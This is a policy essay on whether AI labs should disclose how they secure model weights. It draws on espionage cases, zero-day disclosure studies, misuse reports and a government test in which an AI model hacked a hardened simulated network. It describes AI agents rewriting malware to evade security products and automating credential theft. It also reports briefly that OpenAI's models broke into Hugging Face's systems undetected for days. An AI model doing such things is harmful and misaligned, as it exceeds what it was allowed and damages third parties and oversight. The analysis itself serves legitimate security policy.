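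The study's ratings also come from expert judgement, mostly that of 20 workshop participants, rather than from a count of real leaks. They show that a lab's secrets could leak through conversation, but not how often foreign services have obtained them that way.

A service looking for someone to approach may be able to use the background-check files stolen from OPM, which recorded applicants' money troubles, drug use and mental health consultations. Anyone who once applied for a clearance and now works at an AI lab might be in them.

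### The cases that nobody hears about

The intrusions at OPM, Microsoft and F5 became famous because the attackers succeeded. A state service that studies a company and learns nothing useful doesn't usually make the news, so a list of known cases makes success look far more common than it is.

Publicly known cases can overstate how often foreign services succeed in learning companies' defences, while understating how many companies they have succeeded against. Suppose that these services study 100 companies in a year and learn the defences of 30. If ten of the successes and one of the 70 failures become public, a reader might conclude that the services succeed about 91 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent. The reader would also think that they had succeeded against ten companies rather than 30.

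The victims also made these attacks easier. OPM let nearly everyone log in with only a password, and Microsoft had left in place an old test account that could be used to reach its executives' mailboxes. A lab might make the same mistakes, and Joyce was amazed at how often simple ones gave attackers access. But these breaches are weak evidence that attackers would succeed against a more careful target.

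Research on zero-days avoids some of this bias because it counts discovered flaws instead of famous break-ins. The strong version of Swire's market comparison requires skilled attackers to know roughly the same things. If they did, a flaw that one of them found would soon become known to the rest.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined about 200 secret zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, most of them reported to software makers, and put the yearly figure at 15 to 20 percent. The estimates differ partly because hidden flaws may be harder to find than reported ones. By either estimate, an attacker who knows of an open weakness usually can't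 assume that a rival knows of it, and a lab shouldn't assume so either.

That is good evidence against publishing an open weakness on the grounds that everyone already knows about it. It's weaker evidence that the lab is safe, because, as Shostack points out, an attacker needs to know only enough to get in. Suppose Larkfield's software contains ten unknown flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and the chances of outsiders finding each one are independent. The chance that outsiders find at least one within a year is 44 percent at RAND's rate, and between 80 and 89 percent at the rates from Herr and his colleagues.

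The ten-flaw calculation overstates what any one service would find, because both studies count discoveries by anyone. But both studies predate AI models that are good at finding flaws, and services that search with similar models might find the same flaws more often.

Zero-days are also only a small part of the subject. Joyce thought they were overrated because "persistence and focus" would get his teams into a large corporate network without them. The rates don't measure how often a service steals a password or recruits an engineer. They also can't be applied directly to Larkfield's alarm threshold, because outsiders can't buy a copy of the alarm and search it for flaws at home, as they can with a popular program.

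### What is publicly known about AI labs

No government or lab appears to have publicly documented a state service learning how an AI lab protects its weights. Several documented events come close. Ding took secrets from a company that builds leading models, but the judge found no proof that he colluded with a state. The forum members who guessed the address of Anthropic's Mythos model learned something about its defences, but they were not spies.

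The New York Times revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board but not the public, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year after it happened, and still has only the company's belief about who was behind it.

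Claims that states have penetrated AI labs go much further than the known incidents. Harris and Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, reported that China is almost certainly inside the leading labs, based partly on interviews with people who had worked in intelligence and at the labs. Those people may well have known things they couldn't say publicly, but the public version of the report doesn't identify an intrusion at a named lab that an outsider could check. "Penetrated" is also vague. It could mean that a service has one informant in the sales department, or that it knows every alarm on the weight servers.

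Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the labs treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their most important secrets to China. He had worked inside a leading lab, so his description of its habits deserves attention, but he inferred his conclusion about China from those habits. The secrets he worried about were research ideas and weights. The ratings that the press reported in December 2026 support his claim that security was weak. A lab at or just below SL3 probably couldn't stop a top-tier service that went after its weights, but the ratings don't show whether a service has tried.

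Remarks by former officials are easy to misread in the same way. Hackett quotes Joyce telling his audience to "consider that you're already penetrated". Like Kerckhoffs's rule about ciphers, this is sound advice for any defender, even a company that no spy has heard of, so it should not be read as a report that spies have already broken in.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the labs have kept their secrets, because a successful operation might never come to light. A service that learned about Larkfield's alarm from a talkative engineer would leave no trace in any log. If Larkfield did find out, it might say nothing, or a government might ask it to delay disclosure, as happened with F5.

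Someone might think there is a 50 percent chance that a foreign service has learned a particular lab's implementation details. If such an operation had a one in ten chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 47 percent. Even if that chance were one in two, the estimate would fall only to 33 percent.

The worked example assumed that nine in ten top-tier attempts come from attackers who already have the details. Public evidence neither establishes nor rules out a share that high for AI labs. The intrusions at OPM, Microsoft and F5 make a share close to zero hard to believe for a lab that a strong service has spent a year studying. The share could easily be low for a lab that the same service hasn't yet studied.

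## How much lesser attackers gain from published detail

In the worked example, mid-tier attackers committed most of the extra thefts after Larkfield, the fictional developer, published how its defences work. That result rests on a guess that knowing the details triples such an attacker's chance of success. Nobody has tested the guess at an AI lab, but researchers have measured what attackers do when a flaw in ordinary software becomes public.

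### Before and after a flaw becomes public

It's hard to study attacks on a flaw that only the attackers know about, because investigators don't know what to look for. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) therefore started with flaws that had already become public. They identified malicious files that exploited those flaws, then used records from the security company Symantec to check when each file had first appeared on a customer's computer. The records covered about 300 million files that customers had downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, somebody had been using the flaw as a zero-day.

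Dumitras's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* found 18 zero-days disclosed between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The shortest time was 19 days, the longest was 30 months, and the median was eight months. These times are minimums, because the records show only when an attack using the flaw first reached one of Symantec's customers.

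Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, 183 to 85,000 more malicious files exploiting the flaws appeared each day, and the volume of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold.

Critics of secrecy can point out that a few attackers already knew during the ten months before publication. But many more attackers followed once the details were public, which defenders can cite in favor of secrecy. As in the two-tier calculation, early knowledge among a few attackers didn't make publication harmless to everyone else.

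But the few attackers who knew about the flaws early weren't necessarily spies. One of the flaws helped Stuxnet attack industrial control systems, while another let the Conficker worm infect about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. Bilge and Dumitras didn't try to classify the attackers as states or criminals.

The 100,000-fold figure also overstates what attackers gained from the disclosure, because it counts versions of malicious files rather than attackers or victims, and one criminal can repackage the same attack thousands of times. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging explained the whole increase and thought it more likely that criminals were copying proven attacks into other malware. Their method also missed about eight known zero-days a year, some of them used in targeted attacks, so there were probably more attacks before disclosure than their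 data show.

Market prices also indicate what disclosure is worth to an attacker. A new zero-day sold for between $5,000 and $500,000 at the time. Buyers sometimes paid in instalments that stopped if a patch appeared, so the price depended partly on the flaw staying secret. A criminal group with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could have afforded a few zero-days, while a hobbyist with $1,000 had to wait until a flaw became public.

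### Telling everyone, or telling the software's maker first

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of publication from the effects of other events around the same time. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, instead compared two ways of disclosing software flaws. Under full disclosure, the finder tells everyone immediately. Under limited disclosure, the finder first tells the software's maker or security companies, giving them time to prepare a defence.

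In a summary for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra say they studied 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a student's account of the paper. The researchers matched the alerts with the American government's database of software flaws, then used several statistical models to estimate how quickly attacks spread, how many firms they reached, and how likely a firm not yet attacked was to suffer its first attack on a given day.

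Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, and it raised the daily risk of a first attack. It didn't change the total number of attacks, which started sooner but ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer from the earlier end that full disclosure also made firms protect themselves faster, because attackers move on when an attack stops working. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

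The early end would be little comfort to an AI lab, which can't get stolen weights back.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when people were reporting more flaws overall. Attackers may choose such periods because defenders are too busy to handle every flaw. If so, 2026 is a bad time to publish an unfixed flaw. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

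Both kinds of flaw eventually became public, so the study measures the effect of earlier, wider publication and does not show what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret. The people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose them, and the ones they announced immediately may have differed from the rest.

### From software flaws to a lab's defences

Both studies concern open weaknesses, which hardly anyone wants labs to publish before fixing them. The dispute is about descriptions of defences that work, and there are reasons to expect these to help attackers less. A flaw in Windows exposes millions of computers, so thousands of criminals have a use for it, whereas knowing the threshold on Larkfield's alarm doesn't give anyone access.

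Publication also helps the defence less, as Swire's model suggests. In Mitra and Ransbotham's study, publicity seems to have made hundreds of separate firms act faster, but Larkfield can order its own engineers to act. Outside pressure might make Larkfield spend more on security, but neither study measured that effect.

A description may also stay useful for longer than a software flaw. The flaw is useless once everyone has installed a patch, but the servers that hold the weights may stay in the same place for years.

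The two studies can't show whether published details triple a mid-tier attacker's chance of success, raise it by a tenth, or leave it unchanged. But they are good evidence that less capable attackers pay attention to what others publish. Exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure for 42 percent of the other flaws that Bilge and Dumitras followed.

### What criminals look for in public material

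Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several attackers who searched public material on a large scale. Anthropic caught them using its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026.

One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and scanned them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. A Russian espionage group collected information from public sources to choose people for phishing emails. In the case closest to using a description of a company's defences, an extortionist appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions (reports of flaws that outsiders send a company in return for payment) to study particular targets before attacking them. The extortionist also claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 by reporting flaws to two of the companies they were extorting.

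A report on a flaw that a company has already fixed can still reveal implementation details, such as how its systems fit together. At least one extortionist seems to have thought such details worth collecting. Anthropic doesn't say what the extortionist learned from them or whether the attacks would have worked without them.

Job advertisements and suppliers' case studies could reveal similar details. Readers can learn roughly the same thing from an advertisement for an engineer who knows a particular firewall as from a page on Larkfield's website. The two studies of software flaws don't cover this kind of material, so they can't show how much attackers gain from it.

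Nobody could read the 1.8 million apps by hand, and most of them must have contained nothing of use. When software does the reading, a criminal doesn't need a reason to think a particular page is worth the time, so a lab can no longer assume that a dull technical document will escape notice.

### Smaller groups with larger reach

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. In one case, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work in that theft. Another intruder went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three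 hours.

States are using the same tools. The Russian group in Anthropic's report matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, the hackers who read Microsoft's email. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. That kind of automation makes strong attackers cheaper to run too, so states may also have improved even if the gap in skill has narrowed.

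Anthropic picked these cases because they were the most notable, and it can't see attackers who use other companies' models or escape its detection. The cases show what small groups can now do, but not how many succeed. None of the attackers described here stole a leading model's weights.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws that companies were patching. By 24 November the agency was describing a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and they combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

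If criminals mostly get in through familiar mistakes, a lab that has made those mistakes is vulnerable whether or not it publishes details of its security. If it has avoided them, few of these attackers may reach the defences it is hiding.

### A hardened network for $168

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave a much stronger demonstration. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks for the models to attack. In earlier networks, the designers deliberately left a weak route for the models to find. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far, has no such route.

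The cyber test imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

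Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse for hacking were off.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more internal access than the institute had intended, though no login credentials, so they started as if they already had a foothold.
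- The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users.
- The models had no internet access.

The test is unusually relevant here because the models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a description of the network, a supplier's manual or an old job advertisement. They formed theories about how the network worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is good evidence that a capable model, once inside a network, can work out a great deal without being told.

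The lack of a security team in Zero Energy suggests the opposite. An intruder at Larkfield would risk setting off the alarm, but nobody in Zero Energy would have responded to one, so the models could experiment with almost no risk. The institute says its results don't show whether a model could avoid detection on a live network.

The test also didn't compare attackers who had a description of the defences with attackers who didn't. That comparison would be fairly easy to run by giving the model the design documents in half of the runs and measuring how much time and money they save. If human defenders were on duty, it could also show how often the runs with the documents go undetected. The results would be a better replacement for the guess in the worked example than either study of software flaws. The institute's next version will instead compare a model that starts outside the network with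 one that already has a foothold.

At $168 a run, an amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could pay for five attempts, and an OC3 group with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000. Money alone isn't enough for either, because the public version of the model has safeguards and OpenAI vets people who want fewer restrictions.

Those restrictions may hold attackers back for only a limited time. On an older and easier simulated network, open models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind the best closed models, The Decoder reported. A test run cost $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If the seven-month gap held, criminals would have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, by the middle of 2027. The AI Security Institute warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the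 most recent jumps in ability.

Real software is also harder to attack than the result suggests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real systems the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and none of the hardest grade. Attacking a lab that reaches SL4 or SL5 should be more like those challenges than like attacking an unmonitored network with a configuration error.

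### Does cheap hacking make secrecy worth more or less?

On one reading, secrecy is now worth less. If a model can work out a network's layout overnight for $168, hiding the layout protects it for a night. Anthropic takes roughly this view in its threat report, where it calls "security through obscurity" no longer viable because AI can make sense of unusual configurations. (The company still withholds details of its own controls, but it could reply that it doesn't rely on their staying hidden.)

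On the other reading, secrecy matters more. A description helps only someone with the skill to act on it. A criminal who learned the model number of Larkfield's firewall in 2020 still had to find a flaw in it, and most criminals couldn't. If AI can search for the flaw, the model number becomes more dangerous to publish, and more people will try to use it.

The worked example can include both easier reconnaissance, which increases the share of attackers who already know the details, and easier exploitation, which increases the number of attempts and their chance of success. In the table, easier exploitation doubles all the mid-tier figures for attempts and success and leaves the top tier unchanged. All the numbers are still invented.

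| Change among mid-tier attackers | Attempts a year | Already know the details | Success without and with the details | Thefts that publication adds | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10% | 0.002 and 0.006 | 0.164 | 19.5% |
| Cheap reconnaissance only | 40 | 50% | 0.002 and 0.006 | 0.100 | 11.9% |
| Cheap exploitation only | 80 | 10% | 0.004 and 0.012 | 0.596 | 38.2% |
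| Both | 80 | 50% | 0.004 and 0.012 | 0.340 | 21.8% |

With both changes, publication adds about twice as many thefts as before, even though half of the mid-tier attackers already know the details on the page. The share of thefts that outside pressure has to prevent barely changes, because thefts are now more common with or without the page. Publication would add no more thefts than it originally did only if at least 77.5 percent of mid-tier attackers found out the details on their own.

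AI makes much less difference to a lab that publishes only which attackers it expects to stop. Even if that statement became twice as useful to an attacker, pressure would have to prevent only about 0.7 percent of thefts, up from 0.6 percent.

The two readings probably apply to different parts of a lab's defences. AI agents can probe internet-facing systems day and night, so Larkfield will gain little by hiding how those systems work. The alarm threshold on the weight servers is still hard to learn from outside. Some criminals who could never have broken in before will now manage it, and knowing the threshold will be more useful to them than it used to be. Easier hacking therefore seems to strengthen the case for secrecy most in detection, provided somebody at Larkfield responds when the alarm goes off.

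This depends on defenders keeping up. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An alarm that brings in an engineer 20 minutes later may be too slow to stop an attacker using AI, even if Larkfield has kept the alarm's threshold secret.

### The outsiders who reached Mythos

An intruder may need little to get into an AI lab's model. In April 2026, members of a private Discord chat channel that collected information about unreleased models gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it regularly for about two weeks before the press found out. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and they weren't using the model for hacking.

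The outsiders guessed the model's address from a naming convention, which Claw Times, crediting Fortune, traces to an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. If that's right, a theft from one company in Anthropic's supply chain helped people who already had a contractor's login at another.

The one published fact that clearly mattered was the company's announcement of the model, not any detail of Anthropic's defences. The group learned from the announcement that there was something to look for. A company can hardly launch a product without telling anyone, even if it offers the product to only a few customers.

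Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same incident. According to The Next Web, an outsider told the company in April that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview could be reached through it for about two of them. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The dates fit the Discord group, but the account of that group involves a guessed address and a contractor's credentials rather than a flaw and an API key.

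No one took the weights in either account, so the case is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protected them. It fits better with RAND's decision to grade insiders alongside criminal syndicates, because a contractor's login helped this group more than a large budget would have.

The same risk report does contain a sentence that could have helped a mid-tier attacker. Anthropic now thinks that, before April 2026, someone could probably have used its models without the filters against biological weapons by getting a job at one of its vendors. A group with no hacking skills could have done this. Anthropic published the sentence in August, about four months after closing the gap.

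## What policymakers, investors and the public cannot judge

Until December 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how well OpenAI and Anthropic guarded their model weights, except what the companies chose to publish. On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated both companies at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report.

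If labs' silence falls mainly on outsiders, as critics of secrecy say, this leak should have taught outsiders a lot.

### What RAND could judge from outside

Two former officials spoke to the newspaper under their own names. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The unnamed sources' estimate was slightly more favourable, since "at or just below" leaves open that one or both had reached the level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security does not match what they say about risk. She also knows the attacker's side of the work, because she led intelligence operations at the NSA, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

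Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

If RAND's rating was about right even though RAND never went inside, a well-informed outsider can estimate a lab's level of protection, and silence hides less than the critics claim. But if the rating was wrong, even the organisation that invented the scale can't judge a lab from outside, so an ordinary voter can't either.

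Anthropic could resolve the dispute by giving RAND access, as it did for METR to study the speed of its research. In its reply, as reported by Faisal, the company objected that RAND lacked access but gave no rating of its own.

Other outsiders had already made similar guesses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, had described the leading companies' security as roughly equivalent to SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had put most labs at SL2 to SL3. This agreement makes the leaked ratings somewhat more believable. But people who study lab security read the same few documents and talk to one another, so a shared mistake would show up in all their estimates.

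Someone who followed this small literature therefore learned fairly little on 4 December. Most legislators, investors and voters don't follow it.

### What the ratings added

Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that the labs had already admitted the main point. In August, Anthropic put the most sophisticated state attacks out of scope and said that no frontier developer could stop them. Anyone who had read that knew a Chinese intelligence service might be able to steal Anthropic's models, so the headlines about Chinese hackers led with the least surprising part of the story.

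The words "just below" were more informative, but they could describe very different weaknesses. A lab slightly short of SL3 might be vulnerable to criminal syndicates, which Anthropic says it aims to stop. Or it might fall short only on insiders, whom RAND expects an SL3 lab to stop and whom Anthropic partly excludes from its aim. A customer worried about extortion gangs would care a great deal about the first weakness and perhaps little about the second. Either company could say in one sentence which applies, without describing any of its controls.

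The ratings also came from someone other than the companies and used the same scale for both. That probably made them more useful for judging OpenAI than Anthropic, which had published which attackers it did not expect to stop. But the newspaper's sources described both companies with the same phrase, so readers still can't tell which is better protected.

Customers could easily read too much into the ratings, because RAND's scale covers only the protection of model weights. A lab might guard its customers' files better or worse than its models. Large customers usually ask instead for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's security controls work as the company describes them. Suppliers commonly share these reports under a confidentiality agreement. A bank can learn from the report that Larkfield, the fictional developer, requires two approvals for access to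 sensitive systems, but not whether ten experienced criminals with a million dollars could steal the weights.

A legislator drafting a bill that sets a minimum level of protection needs to know the labs' current ratings and how much a higher level could slow the development of models. If the leading labs are just short of SL3, they would need only a modest improvement to meet that level but a far larger one to meet SL4. According to Rosen, stronger security could slow development because it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. Outsiders have no good estimate of the slowdown. The labs are in the best position to make one, but they also have the most to lose if the estimate turns out low and Congress acts on it.

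Officials had heard the general warning much earlier. Gladstone AI, the consultancy that later reported China was almost certainly inside the labs, advises federal agencies. In June 2024, after Gladstone had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, The Washington Times (2024) summed up its findings by calling some labs' protection against espionage "pitiful". It is hard to base a legal requirement on that description, and much easier to base one on a security level from one to five, even if the level is disputed.

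### How readers get it wrong

One objection to telling the public more is that people will misunderstand it, and this happened in coverage of the ratings within a day. The summary of Mehta's article said that reviewers had placed both companies "below the required Rand Corporation Level 3 standard", but the body said "at or below". The word "required" was also wrong, because RAND offers its levels as a rough guide and labs have no general legal duty to meet them.

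If a newspaper can make two mistakes about a single number, readers will probably make more about a list of ten controls. A reader with no background in security might conclude that ten is a lot, or compare Anthropic's ten with a rival's fourteen and decide that the rival is safer. Neither number measures how well the controls work. Six of Anthropic's ten controls have caveats that the public can't see, so the list could mislead even an expert.

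A lab's security posture is easier to understand but can also mislead. A lab that says it does not expect to stop a major state's intelligence service sounds negligent to someone who doesn't know that nobody else in the industry can stop one either.

This is a better argument for writing the sentence carefully and having every lab publish one than it is for silence. Hardly any voters read a company's accounts, and many of those who tried would misread them, but the accounts are still useful because analysts and journalists read them and tell everyone else. Nobody can correct a rumour about an unpublished rating, but a wrong summary of a published one is easy to correct, as anyone can see by comparing Mehta's first paragraph with the rest of the article.

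### What OpenAI told, and to whom

Outsiders also judge a company's security by its past failures, and they depend even more on the company to learn about those. A hacker got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023. The company told its employees that April, 15 months before the public read about it in The New York Times. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had not told the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, and that it kept quiet partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

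In May 2023, about a month after that staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee about how the government should regulate AI. Unless OpenAI had briefed them privately, the senators who questioned him did not know about the intrusion. Knowing about it would have given them a reason to ask how the company kept people out, though it might not have changed much, because the hacker hadn't reached the models themselves.

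Another reply to the critics is that officials can learn what they need in confidence. This is true, and a private briefing can include implementation detail that nobody should publish. But in 2023 the company decided on its own whether the incident concerned the government. The FBI would have been better placed to check the company's belief that the hacker had no ties to a foreign state.

A senator who learns in a confidential briefing that a lab couldn't stop a criminal gang can't repeat it in a debate, so she has to ask her colleagues to trust her. Her voters can't judge whether she did enough about it.

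Rosen also wants the government to share its classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the labs, which she thinks would benefit from them. An official who gives a lab useful advice about a particular threat will probably learn a good deal about its defences. Sharing might therefore inform the government better than requiring labs to file reports, but voters would learn nothing from it.

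In July 2026 the public again had to rely on unnamed sources for an important fact about OpenAI's security, after OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice the hacking, which had gone on for days, until after someone had notified the FBI. Sources told Bloomberg that the models carried out the attack in hours and that a human hacker would have needed weeks. Both accounts could be true if the attack on Hugging Face lasted a few hours within a longer spree.

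The most useful fact here for judging OpenAI's defences is how long the company took to notice its model's activity. An SL3 lab is supposed to detect intruders, and a lab that misses its own model's activity for days might miss a thief for just as long. If the sources are right, OpenAI was not hiding the activity from the public in those first days, because it didn't know about it, and only better monitoring would have helped.

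Once a company in OpenAI's position knew how long it had taken to detect an intrusion, it could publish that delay without describing its detection systems. Microsoft did this after the Russian intrusion into its email. Attackers can learn from the delay that the company was slow to detect an intrusion, but that information is much less useful to them once the company has improved its monitoring.

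Other companies also needed to know how the attack worked. Chris Krebs, who led the American cybersecurity agency CISA during the first Trump administration, told Axios that security chiefs should immediately warn their boards about what was coming. In Swire's model, disclosing how the attack worked is a case of Information Sharing, unlike describing OpenAI's own defences.

### What shareholders can find out

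Investors have more legal protection than voters do against companies withholding information. A company must file a registration statement before it first sells shares to the public, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic warns that its models write a large and growing share of its code, and that misaligned behaviour could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. It also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

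Warnings like these help investors imagine what might go wrong, but they are very little help in comparing labs, because a company can truthfully write that an attack might harm the business whether its security is excellent or poor. To value the shares, an investor would want to know how likely a successful attack is, and would need something closer to a posture statement or a rating.

American disclosure rules for listed companies deal mostly with incidents. Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 give a company four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Companies can leave out technical details about their systems or weaknesses if these would hinder their response. The Commission drew much the same line as the proposal to publish a lab's level of protection but withhold how it works. Even if OpenAI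 had been listed, a hacker's breach of its messaging system might not have counted as material, though a theft of its best model's weights surely would have.

Companies have nevertheless often kept quiet about cyber-attacks. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Companies' shares fell by about 3.6 percent in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, compared with 0.7 percent for disclosed attacks.

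Managers seem to have withheld the worse attacks, which would have hurt the share price more however the news came out, so those figures don't show that hiding an attack costs a company an extra 2.9 percent. The study also can't count attacks that companies hid successfully. But the falls suggest that most investors hadn't known about the attacks, because the discovery of an attack wouldn't have moved the price much if the price had already reflected it.

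Amir and his colleagues estimated from the size of the two reactions that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. A simplified example shows why disclosure lowers the share price less when investors are already suspicious. Suppose an attack will cost Larkfield 1 percent of its value. If investors think there is a 5 percent chance that it has occurred, the share price has fallen by only 0.05 percent, and an announcement will take off another 0.95 percent. At 40 percent, the price has already fallen by 0.4 percent, so confirming the attack takes off another 0.6 percent, and managers gain less by staying silent.

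A theft of model weights might never raise that much suspicion. When criminals steal card numbers, banks notice the fraud and trace it to the shop where the customers used their cards. If a thief copies Larkfield's weights, Larkfield still has them and its customers notice nothing. A rival's model might later behave suspiciously like Larkfield's, but the rival could have trained it on Larkfield's public answers. If managers at AI labs respond to suspicion as the managers in the study did, they would have less reason to announce a theft of weights than a theft of customer data.

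The study covers incidents, so it can't show what investors lose when a lab doesn't disclose its security posture. It does show that managers have an incentive to stay silent when the news is bad. The same is probably true of security posture, since a lab that could stop most state attackers would have strong reason to say so.

At most companies, informed shareholders could vote against the directors. At Anthropic, however, a single special share will give the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body, elects and removes most of the board. Outside shareholders who worry about weight security will be able only to complain or sell. Selling puts some pressure on a company that has to keep raising money for computing power, though a fund manager may give more weight to revenue growth than to a security rating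 from RAND.

### Does informing outsiders improve security?

Even if outsiders learned all of this, the labs might be no safer. The worked example dealt with how many thefts outside pressure would have to prevent, and left open whether it would prevent that many. Nobody has measured the effect for AI labs, and the closest well-studied case involves stolen personal data.

In 2003 California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when their personal information had been stolen. Other states followed at different times. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared how identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission changed between 2002 and 2009 in states with a law and in states that didn't have one yet. Adopting a law reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 percent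 on average. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, had found no statistically significant effect.

The laws could work in two ways. People who receive a notice can watch their bank statements or close an account, and companies that want to avoid sending a million such letters may spend more on security. Only the second could apply to AI labs, because a member of the public who learned that Larkfield had lost its weights would have no similar way to protect themselves. The effect of embarrassment alone is therefore probably smaller than 6.1 percent.

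Other differences suggest that disclosure could work better for AI labs than notification laws did for companies holding personal data. The laws covered every such company, and most of them got very little attention, whereas the handful of AI labs get a great deal from governments, large customers and the press. Notification laws also reveal only failures, while a posture statement lets outsiders complain before anything has gone wrong. Complaints about the protection of weights do little good after that.

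With those doubts in mind, suppose that pressure on Larkfield cut thefts of its weights by the same 6.1 percent. The other numbers are the invented ones from the worked example.

| What Larkfield publishes | Which thefts pressure reduces | Added by publication, per year | Prevented by pressure, per year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation detail | All | 0.164 | 0.051 | 0.113 more |
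| Implementation detail | Mid-tier only | 0.164 | 0.015 | 0.149 more |
| Posture | All | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.037 fewer |
| Posture | Mid-tier only | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.002 fewer |

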